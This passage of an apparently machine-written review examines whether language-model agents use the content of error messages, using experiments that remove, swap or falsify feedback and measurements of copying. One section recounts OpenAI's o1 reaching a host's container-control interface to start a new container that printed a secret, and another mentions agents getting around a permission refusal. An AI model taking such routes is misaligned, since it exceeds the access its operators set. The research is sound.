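# Do AI agents use what error messages say? Experiments that remove, degrade or falsify feedback

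## What it means for an agent to use an error message, and how to test it

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or querying a database, and other software carries them out. When an action fails, the agent usually receives a short text, called error feedback here. Its next move, called the fallback action, is to repeat the action, change it, take another route or stop. Developers mostly assume that the words of the error feedback guide the fallback action. Researchers have begun to test this assumption by deleting, replacing or falsifying the words and checking whether the agent acts differently.

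### The agent loop

The software around the model, the harness, runs the calls that the model writes and controls what text the model sees next. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle tool calls* gives a simple example of a failed call. An agent calls a weather tool but leaves out the location. The harness returns the text "Error: Missing required 'location' parameter" and flags the result as an error. The call and result both go into the transcript, the record of earlier actions and results, which the model reads before it acts again. Anthropic expects its model Claude to repeat the call with the location filled in, and to make two or three corrected attempts before it apologises to the user.

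Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the loop as one line:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

Here C is the text the model reads at a given step, a is its action, o is the result that comes back, and ⊕ means "append". Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, call the first request that contains a failed result the decision step. The equation implies that the model has access to the failure only through the text. If two different failures leave exactly the same text, the model's action probabilities are the same after both.

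In the second failure on Anthropic's page, the weather service is down and the error text includes the code HTTP 500. The model is expected to tell the user. In the first failure, the transcript already contained the call with no location, so a model could have spotted the gap even if the error text had been only "failed". Sensible responses to the two errors therefore don't establish that the model relied on the text of both messages.

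The same ambiguity affects a design decision in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The proposal *input validation errors as tool execution errors* moved errors about bad arguments to a channel that the model can read. It was motivated by a flight-booking tool that rejects past dates. The coding editor Cursor tended to send dates in 2024, and it sent the same request three times when the explanation never reached the model. Delivering the message is surely an improvement, but the example doesn't show whether the reason would stop the repeated requests, or whether any clear notice of failure would.

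### What a new route shows about an agent's goals

Observers sometimes take a detour around an obstacle as evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal. A well-known case comes from OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), in a passage that the forum post *Surprising misuse and alignment relevant excerpts* reproduces. The model o1 had to read a secret string from a container, an isolated environment for running software, and the container would not start. The model found an interface that controlled the containers on the host machine, tried to debug the broken one, failed, and started a new copy with a command that printed the secret. OpenAI described this as benign, and also as showing "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". (Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to go after the same useful means, such as access and resources.)

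Psychologists have long made this inference, treating a fixed end reached by varying means as a sign of purpose. But it requires comparing the model's behavior after different failures, which a single episode doesn't allow. If the model would have looked for a control interface after any failure, the detour is a habit triggered by failure, and an observer can learn little from it about whether the model represented this obstacle or this goal. Such a habit could be just as dangerous, but it would need a different fix.

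Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that there is no established method for attributing goals to agents, and that behaviour alone is weak evidence, partly because an agent that lacks a goal can look like one that is unable to reach it. In one experiment, they put the open model GPT-OSS-20B in a grid where it had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Its successes with the door in place could not have shown that it would pursue the key when the key had no use. Changing an error message can similarly test whether an agent's fallback actions depend on what the message says.

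### Four explanations of a fallback action

The simplest explanation for an agent's response to an error is that it follows a fixed script. Any failure triggers the same routine, such as trying another tool or listing the directory, regardless of the message's content. The script may have several steps and still use only the fact that something failed.

Copying is a different mechanism. Language models tend to reproduce text they have just read, so a failed call in the transcript makes the model more likely to write that call again. The model can also copy names and values from an error message into its next call. Gumaan's test for copying keeps the failed call fixed and changes only the reply, which reports a failure, reports a success or just acknowledges the call. If the agent is only copying, it should be about equally likely to repeat the call after each of the three replies.

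Many error messages also contain a next step, such as "log in first". An agent shows literal obedience when it carries out that step, or stops because it can't, without estimating what went wrong. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, call one form of this literal compliance: an agent can't perform the suggested step and gives up on a repair it could have made with its own tools.

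The remaining possibility, and the one developers hope for, is that the agent estimates the cause of the failure from the message and the rest of the transcript, and uses that estimate to choose a route. "Estimate" here means only that the agent chooses the same route when the same cause is worded differently, and that contrary evidence can change its choice.

The explanations predict different results when an experimenter alters the message. In the table, "removed" means that the agent is told only that something failed.

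| Explanation | Message removed | Message shortened | Swapped with another failure's message | Made false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Same move | Same move | Same move | Same move, as long as the text still reports a failure |
| Copying | The failed call still tends to recur, since it remains in the transcript | Changes only if the cut removes words the agent would have reused | Names and values from the other failure appear in the next call | False names and values appear in the next call; even a false report of success does little to stop repeats |
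| Literal obedience | The agent loses its reason to take the named step | Changes only if the cut removes the step | The agent tries the other failure's step, or stops if it can't | The agent tries the false step even when other evidence contradicts it |
| Estimate of the cause | The choice falls back on other evidence; more spread, or a check to find out | Little change while the cause remains recognisable | The agent takes the route that fits the other cause, unless other evidence rules that cause out | The agent follows a plausible falsehood and checks or discounts an implausible one |

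Shortening an error message can remove nearly all its words and still leave the cause. For example, a harness could cut a long login error down to the number 401. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2023) quotes the HTTP standard for web requests, in which that code means that the request "lacks valid authentication credentials". Agents that follow a fixed script, obey the message literally or estimate the cause might all behave as before after this cut, or might not, depending on whether the longer message included a step to take.

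Mixtures are also likely. One agent might copy after a malformed call and estimate causes after a network fault. When a true message names both the cause and the matching step, obedience and estimation predict the same move. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to give the cause without the step, or pair a correct cause with a wrong step, as Xu and Wu do in their comparison of error texts.

### Manipulations and the controls they need

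An ablation removes one part of the feedback and keeps everything else the same, which is hard to do in practice. Deleting an error message may also hide the fact that anything failed, and then the test measures awareness of failure instead of use of the stated reason. The deletion also shortens the transcript, which has effects of its own. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) controlled for length by inserting either records of failed actions or neutral text with the same number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. They held the state of the environment and the number of remaining actions fixed. The failure records lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than the neutral text did, a difference that transcript length can't explain.

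Experiments also need to separate the effect of an error message from the effect of the extra attempt that comes with it, which sometimes succeeds by luck. Resampling, which means trying again with no feedback, measures how often luck alone is enough. A model that writes a correct program one time in five will produce at least one correct program in four independent attempts about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). Without the resampling comparison, all of that success could be wrongly attributed to error messages.

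Placebo feedback looks like error feedback but contains no information about the failure. Mismatched feedback is genuine text from a different failure. *Form, Not Content* (İşcan, 2026) used both in a study of small code-writing models that retry failed programs. The placebo kept the task, layout and scaffolding of the retry prompt and replaced only the facts about the error. The mismatched version contained plausible error facts from a different task. The models generated four programs per task with each version, so no version had the advantage of extra attempts.

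İşcan then set a rule with two gates, both based on how far one version of the feedback leads another. The lead is the number of tasks solved only with the first version minus the number solved only with the second. On a set of 40 tasks, real feedback had to lead the baseline without the intervention by at least three to pass the first gate, and lead the placebo and the mismatched version by at least five each to pass the second. Feedback that passes only the first gate has helped through its form. The rule is strict for so few tasks, and İşcan notes that failing it does not prove that real and placebo feedback are equivalent.

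It is hard to make a placebo that removes only the facts about the error. The one in İşcan's pilot also removed the task description and substituted a made-up function name. Agents would have done much better with real feedback than with this placebo, for reasons unrelated to errors. İşcan caught the defect during the pilot and rewrote the placebo.

Falsified feedback misreports what happened, why it happened or what would fix it. Unlike a mismatched message, the experimenter writes it for the situation at hand. A mismatched message may mention a file the agent has never touched, which hints that the message is wrong. Falsified feedback can fit the transcript perfectly, so it is a stronger test of whether a message's content affects what the agent does, but it is less useful for testing whether the agent can spot a bad message.

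### An invented example

In this invented example, an agent calls a tool to read a file on a shared drive, and the call fails. Either the agent's login has expired, or somebody has moved the file to another folder. The agent has no evidence about which happened except the result the tool returns. An experimenter runs the agent many times with each of three results: "Session expired", "No such file", or a bare notice that the call failed.

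| Next action | "Session expired" | Bare notice | "No such file" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in again | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Search for the file | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Repeat the same call | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Stop and tell the user | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The model reads only the transcript, so the same three columns cover both obstacles. When the login has really expired, the "Session expired" column is the true-message condition and the "No such file" column is the swapped one. When the file has moved, the roles are reversed.

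Total variation distance measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Add up the absolute differences, action by action, and halve the sum:

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|$$

The total variation distance between P and Q runs from 0, for identical behaviour, to 1, for behaviour with no overlap. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of actions. For an expired login, the distance between behaviour after the true message and after the bare notice is ½(0.50 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.50. The distance between behaviour after the true message and after the swapped one is ½(0.70 + 0.70 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.75. For the moved file, the distance between the true message and the bare notice is ½(0.20 + 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.45. An agent that followed a fixed script would score 0 in every comparison.

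Because of sampling noise, two batches of ten runs with the same bare notice would differ by about 0.3 on average in this example, and two batches of a hundred by about 0.1. So the distance between conditions is meaningful only when compared with the distance between repeats of one condition. Gumaan avoids sampling by computing the probability that a model assigns to a fixed string. That works less well for models that reason at length before acting. Arghal and colleagues instead counted actions across repeated runs, because after the reasoning the probability of the chosen action had converged to 1 and no longer reflected uncertainty.

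A large distance rules out a pure fixed script but little else, because copying, obedience and estimation can all produce it. Rewording "Session expired" as "no authenticated session exists" provides a further comparison. If the agent estimates causes, the rewording should barely change the probabilities, while a message that gives a different cause should change them a lot.

### Sensitivity, benefit and correctness

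Using an error message can mean three things: the message changes what the agent does (sensitivity), it makes the agent more likely to succeed (benefit), or the agent responds correctly given the information it had (correctness). Papers often report a result about one of these as if it established another.

If logging in is the only move that fixes an expired login in the invented example, the agent's next move succeeds 80% of the time with the true message, 30% with the bare notice and 10% with the swapped message. The agent is highly sensitive to the swapped message, which lowers its success rate by 20 points compared with the bare notice. A different agent that logs in again after every failure would have a distance of zero, because the message never changes its next move. It would still recover from expired logins 100% of the time, more often than the agent that responds to the text.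 A benchmark that contained only expired logins would therefore rank it first, even though it would fail on every moved file.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's strong reaction to feedback doesn't mean the feedback helps it. The experiment kept the agent's loop, prompt, available actions and decoding settings the same and changed only what the tool returned: faithful evidence, misleading evidence or none. The tool searched a Wikipedia-like collection, so the manipulated text was ordinary results rather than error messages, but the same reasoning applies to both. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several pages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with faithful results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with shuffled ones, measured by word overlap with the reference answer. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same three conditions. Qwen2.5-7B also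 did worse than with no evidence when it received wrong passages chosen to be close to the topic, scoring 9.5. These models date from 2024, and the size of the drop may well differ for current agents.

Responding correctly to an error is also different from completing the task. In an example from Woo and colleagues, a data service refuses a request with HTTP 403 because the agent lacks a required token. The agent cannot supply the permission, so in their scheme it should stop and tell the user. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks would score that as a failure, while scoring an agent that found a way around the refusal as a success.

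### When an agent follows or ignores a false message

When an agent acts on a false error message, its mistake can be good evidence that it uses the message's content. Suppose the agent logs in again after reading "Session expired", although its login is still valid. If it does this much less often after a bare notice, the text influenced it. In the invented example, it logs in again 30% of the time after the bare notice and 80% of the time after the message, and the 50-point difference is the evidence. Logging in again is also reasonable when the agent has no other information, even though it fails. But it doesn't show whether the agent estimated the cause of the error, because an agent that simply followed the message's implied instruction would do the same.

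An agent that ignores a false message is harder to interpret. It may register only that the call failed, or it may have had reason to doubt the message. Suppose it had just listed the folder without trouble and the file was not there. Before it sees any message, the probability of an expired login is perhaps 5%, and the probability that the file was moved is 95%. If the tool reports the correct one of these two causes nine times in ten, the message "Session expired" multiplies the odds of an expired login by nine, from 1:19 to 9:19, or a probability of 32%. Searching for the file is still the better choice, so a well-calibrated agent would appear to ignore the message. If the two causes had been equally likely beforehand, the same message would raise the probability of an expired login to 90%, and ignoring it would be a mistake.

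So an experimenter has to vary the other evidence as well as the message. If the agent dismisses "Session expired" only when the folder listing contradicts it, the agent can fairly be said to disbelieve the message. If it does so whatever the listing shows, it is probably insensitive to the message. Zhang and colleagues found that rejecting bad evidence helped only when the agent's own fallback answer was reliable, so doubt isn't always useful.

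Redundant messages cause a similar problem. If a failed call visibly lacks a location, an agent may repair it equally well under any error text. The distance would then be near zero even though the agent had correctly worked out the cause from its own call.

### When the same action is the right one

Repeating a failed action doesn't always mean that an agent ignored the error message. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, defines "adaptation" as the probability that the next action differs from the one that just failed, and interprets it as a test of whether the model notices the error. But an agent that switches tools at random after every failure gets a perfect score, while one that reads "temporarily unavailable" and sensibly tries again gets zero for that step. The benchmark's "loop escape" measure penalises an identical repeat only if the repeat also fails, so the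 score for a retry depends on whether the service recovered in time.

Woo and colleagues instead define the correct action by the kind of error. After a temporary fault, such as HTTP 503, the agent should make the same call again. After an edit that failed because a required text field was empty, it should repeat the call with the field filled in. A missing file has no single correct response in their scheme, so the invented example had to specify that somebody had moved the file. Gumaan's corrective gain measures how much less likely a model is to write an action again once its failure is on record. Because repeating an action is sometimes correct, a measure like this has to be used on failures where repeating is wrong.

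Retrying can be a mistake even when the fault is temporary, because a timeout does not mean the action failed. A payment or database write may have gone through before the connection dropped, so retrying could duplicate it.

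## Small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail

Many developers leave failed calls in the transcript because they expect the record to discourage repeats. Ji (2025) recommends this in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, based on experience with the commercial agent Manus. Ji argues that a model that sees a failed action and its error becomes less likely to make the same mistake, so cleaning up the transcript removes useful evidence. Ji offers no measurements, and warns in the same post that language models imitate whatever pattern fills their context. A recorded failure could therefore also encourage repeats. Gumaan measured which effect was larger in six small open models, and in all six the record of a failure made the failed call more likely.

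### Corrective gain

Let p be the probability that a model gives to one exact string, a the failed action, C the text that the model reads before the attempt, and o the reply. Gumaan's corrective gain is then

$$G = \log p(a \mid C) - \log p(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{fail}}))$$

G is positive if the record makes the failed call less likely and negative if it makes the call more likely. It is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. A difference of one nat is a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability, and ten nats are a factor of about 22,000.

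Such large factors are normal here because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a call has 15 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.3. The whole call then has a probability of about 1 in 70 million. If each token's probability rises to 0.77, the call's probability rises to about 1 in 50. That is a corrective gain of about −14 nats, a more than millionfold increase, but the model would still rarely write that exact call if it sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

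For this test, Gumaan used a fixed set of rules to break correct calls in known ways. One rule changed the tool name `find_contact` to `find_contacts`. Another wrote a date as "September 19, 2026" for a tool that accepts only 2026-09-19. Repeating such a call is always wrong, as the measure requires. If the models had made their own mistakes, comparing model sizes would also have meant comparing different errors, because larger models make rarer and harder ones.

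The six models were tiny by current standards, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All six worked in a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Three also repaired short Python programs. Gumaan created each broken program by making a single edit to a correct solution, such as flipping a comparison, and used the Python interpreter's real output as the error feedback.

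On tool calls, the corrective gain averaged −17.38 nats, or −1.03 nats per token, so each token became about 2.8 times as likely. The gain was negative on at least 90% of test items for every model.

| Model | Corrective gain (nats) | Repeat probability before | Repeat probability after | Exact greedy repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.92 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.62 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
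| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.91 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.50 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.41 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.91 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

On average, the repeat probability in the table rose from 0.06 to 0.54. It covers only four candidate actions (the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls) and leaves out everything else the model might write, so it overstates how often an agent would repeat itself. The last column is closer to what an agent would do. Gumaan checked whether greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, would reproduce the failed call exactly. It never did before the attempt, but it did on 19% of items afterwards.

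Nearly all of those exact repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B had the second-largest shift in nats but no exact repeats. Corrective gain is therefore useful for comparing transcripts for the same model, but it doesn't reliably predict which of two models will repeat a failed call.

Copying also raised the log-probability of the correct call, by 4.30 nats on average. This may be because the correct call resembles the transcript too, often differing from the failed call by a single name or value. But the log-probability of the failed call rose by about 13 nats more, so the failed call became more likely relative to the correct one.

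### Separating the call from the news that it failed

A failure record adds both the text of the call and a report that it failed. With the neutral reply, which only acknowledges the call, Gumaan could split the increase in log-probability, −G, into two terms:

$$-G = \underbrace{\log p(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{neutral}})) - \log p(a \mid C)}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log p(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{fail}})) - \log p(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{neutral}}))}_{\text{meaning}}$$

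The copying term is the effect of having the call in the transcript. The meaning term is the additional effect of reporting that the call failed. It should be negative if the report discourages repeats.

For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the log-probability of the failed call was 9.91 nats higher after the neutral reply than before the attempt, and 13.91 nats higher after the real error. The difference of 4.00 nats is the meaning term, and it has the wrong sign because the error message should have made the failed call less likely. Copying accounts for the other 9.91 nats, which is 71% of the total for this model. The average across the six models is 83%.

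Gumaan also tested a false report that the call had succeeded. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this raised the call's log-probability by 11.01 nats from its level before the attempt, and changing "succeeded" to "failed" added another 2.90 nats. In the other five models, the same change moved the log-probability by between −0.54 and +0.99 nats, which is small compared with totals of 12 to 24 nats.

The comparison can't show that these models barely distinguish failed calls from successful ones. An agent whose call succeeded should go on to the next step, so it has no reason to repeat the call either. A model that interpreted both replies correctly could therefore also show a difference near zero.

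The positive meaning terms also have more than one possible explanation. Gumaan suggests that the error text names the tool and the argument again, which gives the model more to copy. Alternatively, the model may have partly understood the situation. An agent can reasonably move on after an acknowledgement, but after a failure it still has to complete the step, and the right next call looks almost exactly like the wrong one. A model that understood this much and then copied the earlier call carelessly would also show a positive meaning term.

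Program repair gives some support to the second explanation, because there the agent has only one program to write and no next step. The corrective gain was again negative, averaging −73.55 nats over three models. Programs are much longer than tool calls, but the effect per token was about the same size. The meaning term, however, was slightly negative. For SmolLM2-360M, copying contributed 71.02 nats and meaning contributed −0.67 (95% interval −1.16 to −0.19).

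The interpreter's output roughly halved the probability of the failed program compared with a neutral reply, even though Python's error text often quotes the offending line, which should encourage copying. Gumaan takes this as evidence that the models can read error messages to some extent, but that their tendency to copy outweighs the effect of what they read. That seems right, and the result rules out the simplest account, that the words of the error have no effect.

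### Changing what the record contains

If copying is the main cause, changing the error text should have little effect on repeats, while changing how often the failed call appears should have a large effect. Gumaan tested this in the simulated office with two of the models. The figures below show the change in the log-probability of the failed call, in nats, relative to the standard record of the call and its error. Negative numbers mean a repeat is less likely.

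| Change to the record | SmolLM2-135M | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Error cut to the name of its category | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Tool's signature and a hint added to the error | −0.09 | −0.31 |
| Error quotes the failed call again | +1.31 | +0.10 |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.16 | −0.02 |
| Failure moved to before the successful steps | −0.94 | −0.82 |
| Same call fails twice | +3.06 | +3.61 |
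| Same call fails three times | +3.29 | +4.78 |
| A different wrong call fails instead | −15.71 | −11.71 |
| Description of the failure in place of the call | −21.68 | −11.05 |
| Only "attempt 1 failed" | −24.23 | −13.01 |

Neither shortening nor enriching the message had an effect that Gumaan could distinguish from zero, even though the longer version named the argument that the model should have used. However, these figures cover only the failed call. A hint could make the corrected call much more likely without making the failed one less likely, and the table would not show that benefit. The result is good evidence that better wording doesn't counteract copying in these two models, but weaker evidence about whether they use the hint.

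Quoting the failed call inside the error message made SmolLM2-135M more likely to repeat it, but in Qwen2.5-0.5B the effect was small and its interval included zero. Gumaan averages the two results and recommends that harnesses avoid quoting calls back. The advice is easy to follow, but a clear effect in only one model is weak support for it. The evidence from repeated failures is stronger. A second failure of the same call raised the likelihood of another repeat by more than three nats in both models, despite a second error message. Moving the failure further back in the transcript removed less than one nat, so position explains little of the effect.

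The "do not repeat" instruction, which also told the model to change a failed call before trying again, had almost no effect on the failed call's probability. Gumaan compares this with research on negative instructions, in which naming a forbidden word can make a model more likely to produce it. The comparison is loose because the failed call appears in the transcript but not in the instruction.

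Prohibitions can work on a larger model, though unreliably. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 prompts that had an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word had been unlikely before the instruction and in 44% when it had been very likely. The instruction had raised the word's probability in only 27% of the failures. Far more often, it had lowered the probability too little. Gumaan's flat result in two smaller models may therefore not carry over to a model of this size.

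### Controls for the copying explanation

The last rows of the table show tests of whether the failed call's own text causes the effect. In one control, the transcript showed a different wrong call failing, and the models had never written the call that Gumaan scored. This removed most of the effect, but for Qwen2.5-0.5B the scored call was still 2.20 nats more likely than before any attempt. The two wrong calls were variants of the same correct call and shared most of their tokens, so some copying remained. An unrelated failed call would have been a better control.

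Replacing the failed call with a short description reduced repetition much more than any change to the error message did. The description named the tool, gave the type of error and said the call was "not repeatable". It removed 76% of the effect across the six models, and exact greedy repeats fell to 2% in SmolLM2-360M and to zero in the others. The improvement does not seem to depend on the description's wording, because the bare notice "attempt 1 failed" worked slightly better in both models that Gumaan tested with it. That notice brought the failed call's probability back to within one nat of its value before the attempt.

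This result is striking for a developer who wants to stop loops, since the notice contains no information about what went wrong. But it doesn't show that the agent would do better with so little information. An agent that has forgotten its call and doesn't know why it failed may make a different mistake instead of repeating the first.

Real errors are longer than the neutral reply, so in a last control Gumaan padded the neutral reply with meaningless identifiers until the lengths matched. The copying term was 14.50 nats with the short reply and 16.64 with the padded one, so length doesn't produce the copying effect. The meaning term fell from 2.84 to 2.43 nats. The two terms should add up to the same total whichever neutral reply is used, but the totals are 17.3 and 19.1. The two versions probably covered different sets of items, so the small change in the meaning term isn't reliable.

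### What happened when an agent chose its own actions

In all of these measurements, a ready-made mistake was inserted into the transcript. Gumaan also let Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 office tasks by itself, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. The repeat rate below is the share of failed actions that exactly repeated an action that had already failed in that run. A run counts as ending in a loop if it used all its steps and had repeated an action.

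| What the harness did after a failure | Tasks solved | Repeat rate | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error (standard) | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept both and added the "do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Deleted both | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Kept both and banned failed strings | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used the description and the ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |

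The ban works during decoding. When the model has written all but the last token of a call that already failed, the harness blocks that token. The model can still write a corrected call that begins the same way.

Deleting the failed call and its error led to by far the most repetition. With greedy decoding, a model always produces the same action from the same text. Deletion restores the text that led to the mistake, so the model makes the mistake again. The 80% repeat rate is close to the highest possible in runs this short. An agent that succeeds on its first step and then makes the same failing call five times has four repeats among five failures. If the harness sampled tokens at random, a retry could produce a different action, and deletion would probably do less harm.

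The description and the ban both reduced repeats, although with so few tasks the 95% interval for the description's effect just included zero. Neither helped the model solve more tasks. Gumaan writes at one point that the description raised success, but the reported results show a fall from 42% to 33%, or from ten tasks to eight. One reason neither helped is that stopping a repeated call is no use to a model that can't write the right one, and 18% of this model's actions were prose where the harness needed a call, such as an announcement that it had cancelled a meeting.

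An agent can repeat its calls less often without fixing the fault in them. In one task, the agent had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result in a file. The conversion worked, but the agent then passed the file's content as the expression `str(54.6806)`, which the harness couldn't parse. Under the standard harness, it wrote this same call five times in a row. Under the ban, it kept the faulty expression and copied pieces of the error message into an extra argument. These calls didn't count as repeats, even though every one still contained the original fault.

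With the description, the agent also wrote the faulty call five times on this task, even though the transcript no longer contained it. The model could produce the same call again from the goal and the list of tools alone, so removing a failed call from the transcript is evidently not enough to prevent the model from repeating it.

The "do not repeat" instruction produced the opposite pattern. Its effect on repeats was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the agent solved 14 tasks instead of 10, and the 95% interval for that improvement excluded zero. On the conversion task, the agent stopped repeating itself and tried to read and then delete a file that didn't exist. Gumaan doesn't offer a firm explanation for the higher success rate. Four extra tasks for one small model are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to dismiss the instruction because of its effect on one string's probability.

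### Should a harness delete failed attempts?

Gumaan's result on deletion contradicts the advice in Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, which is to clear the context before every retry. Yang gives a mathematical model of an agent that makes several attempts at a task. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀. After a failure, the transcript contains the failed attempt, and each later attempt succeeds with a lower probability, p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is then

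$$P_K = p_0 + (1-p_0)\left[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\right]$$

If failed attempts do harm and a fresh attempt is an independent draw, clearing the context always helps, because it restores p₀ for every attempt. The second assumption is false for Gumaan's greedy agent, which repeats the same attempt when it starts fresh.

Yang's real-world evidence comes from Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, which describes a test of the company's coding agent on 500 real software issues. The agent resolved 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent and all issues equally hard, three attempts would have resolved 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%. Yang attributes the 17.4-percentage-point gap to contamination by earlier failures. Solving the equation for p₁ gives 0.113. If each attempt has eight steps, the error rate per step would be 7.1 times as high after a failure.

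Yang says that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001. A close fit is expected, because the data supply only one number for three attempts and the model has one unknown left to match it. A more ordinary explanation for the gap is that some issues are harder than others, and those that remain after the first attempt are mostly the hard ones. Yang's comparison cases show how large this effect can be. Two other coding agents started afresh on every attempt, with no earlier failures in their context. For one of them, the independence assumption predicted 86.7% success within five attempts, but the agent achieved 49.5%. For the other, the figures were 79.0% and 44.1%. Yang attributes these larger gaps to task difficulty, but doesn't explain why difficulty couldn't also account for the smaller one.

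Verdent's agent may not have been able to see its failed attempts. Verdent describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but doesn't state that the earlier ones stayed in the context. The ratio of 7.1 therefore shouldn't count as a measurement of contamination.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that deletion can help. Using the model Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, they removed failures from existing transcripts as well as inserting failure records. Removing one failed turn raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points, and removing two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. Some of the benefit may come from the shorter transcript. The results for one and two deletions also come from different sets of runs, so the difference between them is hard to interpret.

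These agents also used greedy decoding, but deletion didn't trap them in a loop, probably because of when it happened. Wang and colleagues deleted failures once, a quarter or half of the way through a run, while Gumaan's harness deleted every failure as soon as it happened. After a single deletion, an agent that repeats a mistake can see the new failure. The deleted failure might also have happened several steps earlier, so the remaining text would differ from the text that led to it.

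The same experiment shows that success rates in ordinary runs are a misleading measure of how much past failures in the transcript harm the model. In unmodified runs, Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1% of the time when its transcript contained no failures and 6.7% of the time when failures made up at least 40% of the text. Inserting three failed turns lowered success by only 8 to 9 points, so most of that gap probably reflects the difficulty of the tasks rather than harm from the text.

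Gumaan's practical rule is that the text after a failure must differ from the text before it, and that the difference must not be the failed action itself. The first half follows logically for a greedy agent, which makes the same call whenever it is given the same text. The second half is based on the probability measurements. The trials with a free agent support it as a way to reduce repetition, but not as a way to increase success. Ji's worry about lost evidence also applies, because a description that omits the failed value may hide what the agent needs to correct it.

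### Why the result can't be extended to large models

Within the SmolLM2 family, the effect weakened with model size, from −23.92 nats at 135 million parameters to −13.91 at 1.7 billion. The copying term fell from 21.69 to 11.67 nats, while the meaning term was almost unchanged, at 2.23 and 2.24. The larger model copied less but showed no sign of making better use of the error.

Gumaan fitted a straight line to the results for all six models against the logarithm of their size, and the line reached zero at 37.6 billion parameters. Gumaan reports this figure only to argue against using it. Leaving out one model at a time moves the crossing point between 20 and 79 billion, all more than ten times the size of the largest model tested. Differences in training also matter, since Qwen2.5-0.5B had the same corrective gain as a SmolLM2 model more than three times its size. SmolLM2 is also the only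 family in the study with more than one size, although Gumaan describes the trend as holding within families.

Copying could keep shrinking in larger models, or the meaning of the error could start to outweigh it. Gumaan's measurement could distinguish these possibilities with only a few hundred runs of a model over fixed text. It requires access to the probabilities of whole strings, which is simple with open models but often impossible with commercial ones.

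Studies of larger models on other tasks give conflicting hints. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that, in long tasks with many turns, models made more mistakes when their history contained more of their own errors, and that this was true of large models too. But it also reports that the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

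*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning doesn't always prevent this. Cheng and colleagues gave eleven reasoning models a problem with an incorrect solution and asked them to check it before writing their own. This setup resembles a failed call more closely than a history of errors on earlier turns does, because the mistake concerns the same problem. On ten hard questions from a mathematics competition, the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18%. In a separate test, the researchers told open models that the solution was wrong, and most of the loss in accuracy remained on most tasks.

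The models also copied the structure of wrong answers. In a number puzzle where every answer is a tree of arithmetic operations, new answers were closer in structure to the wrong one than answers written from scratch were. A ban on repeating exact strings would not prevent this. But GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the test, was much less affected. Its accuracy on the same ten questions went from 89% to 88%, and on three other sets of competition problems it changed by between +1 and −6 points.

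## Repeated failed actions in larger agents

The small models that Gumaan tested tended to copy failed calls from the transcript. Larger models repeat themselves less in most tests. But a low repeat rate doesn't by itself show that an agent uses the record of its failures, because an agent that rarely fails has few chances to repeat a failed action. One way to control for this is to start every model partway through the same episode, after the episode has already gone wrong.

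### A frozen loop

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, studied repeated actions in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. They ran agents based on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B and searched the transcripts for repeated actions. After checking by hand that the website wasn't at fault, they froze episodes after the third identical action, and also after the sixth to test more extreme cases. Other models then read each frozen transcript and wrote one next action.

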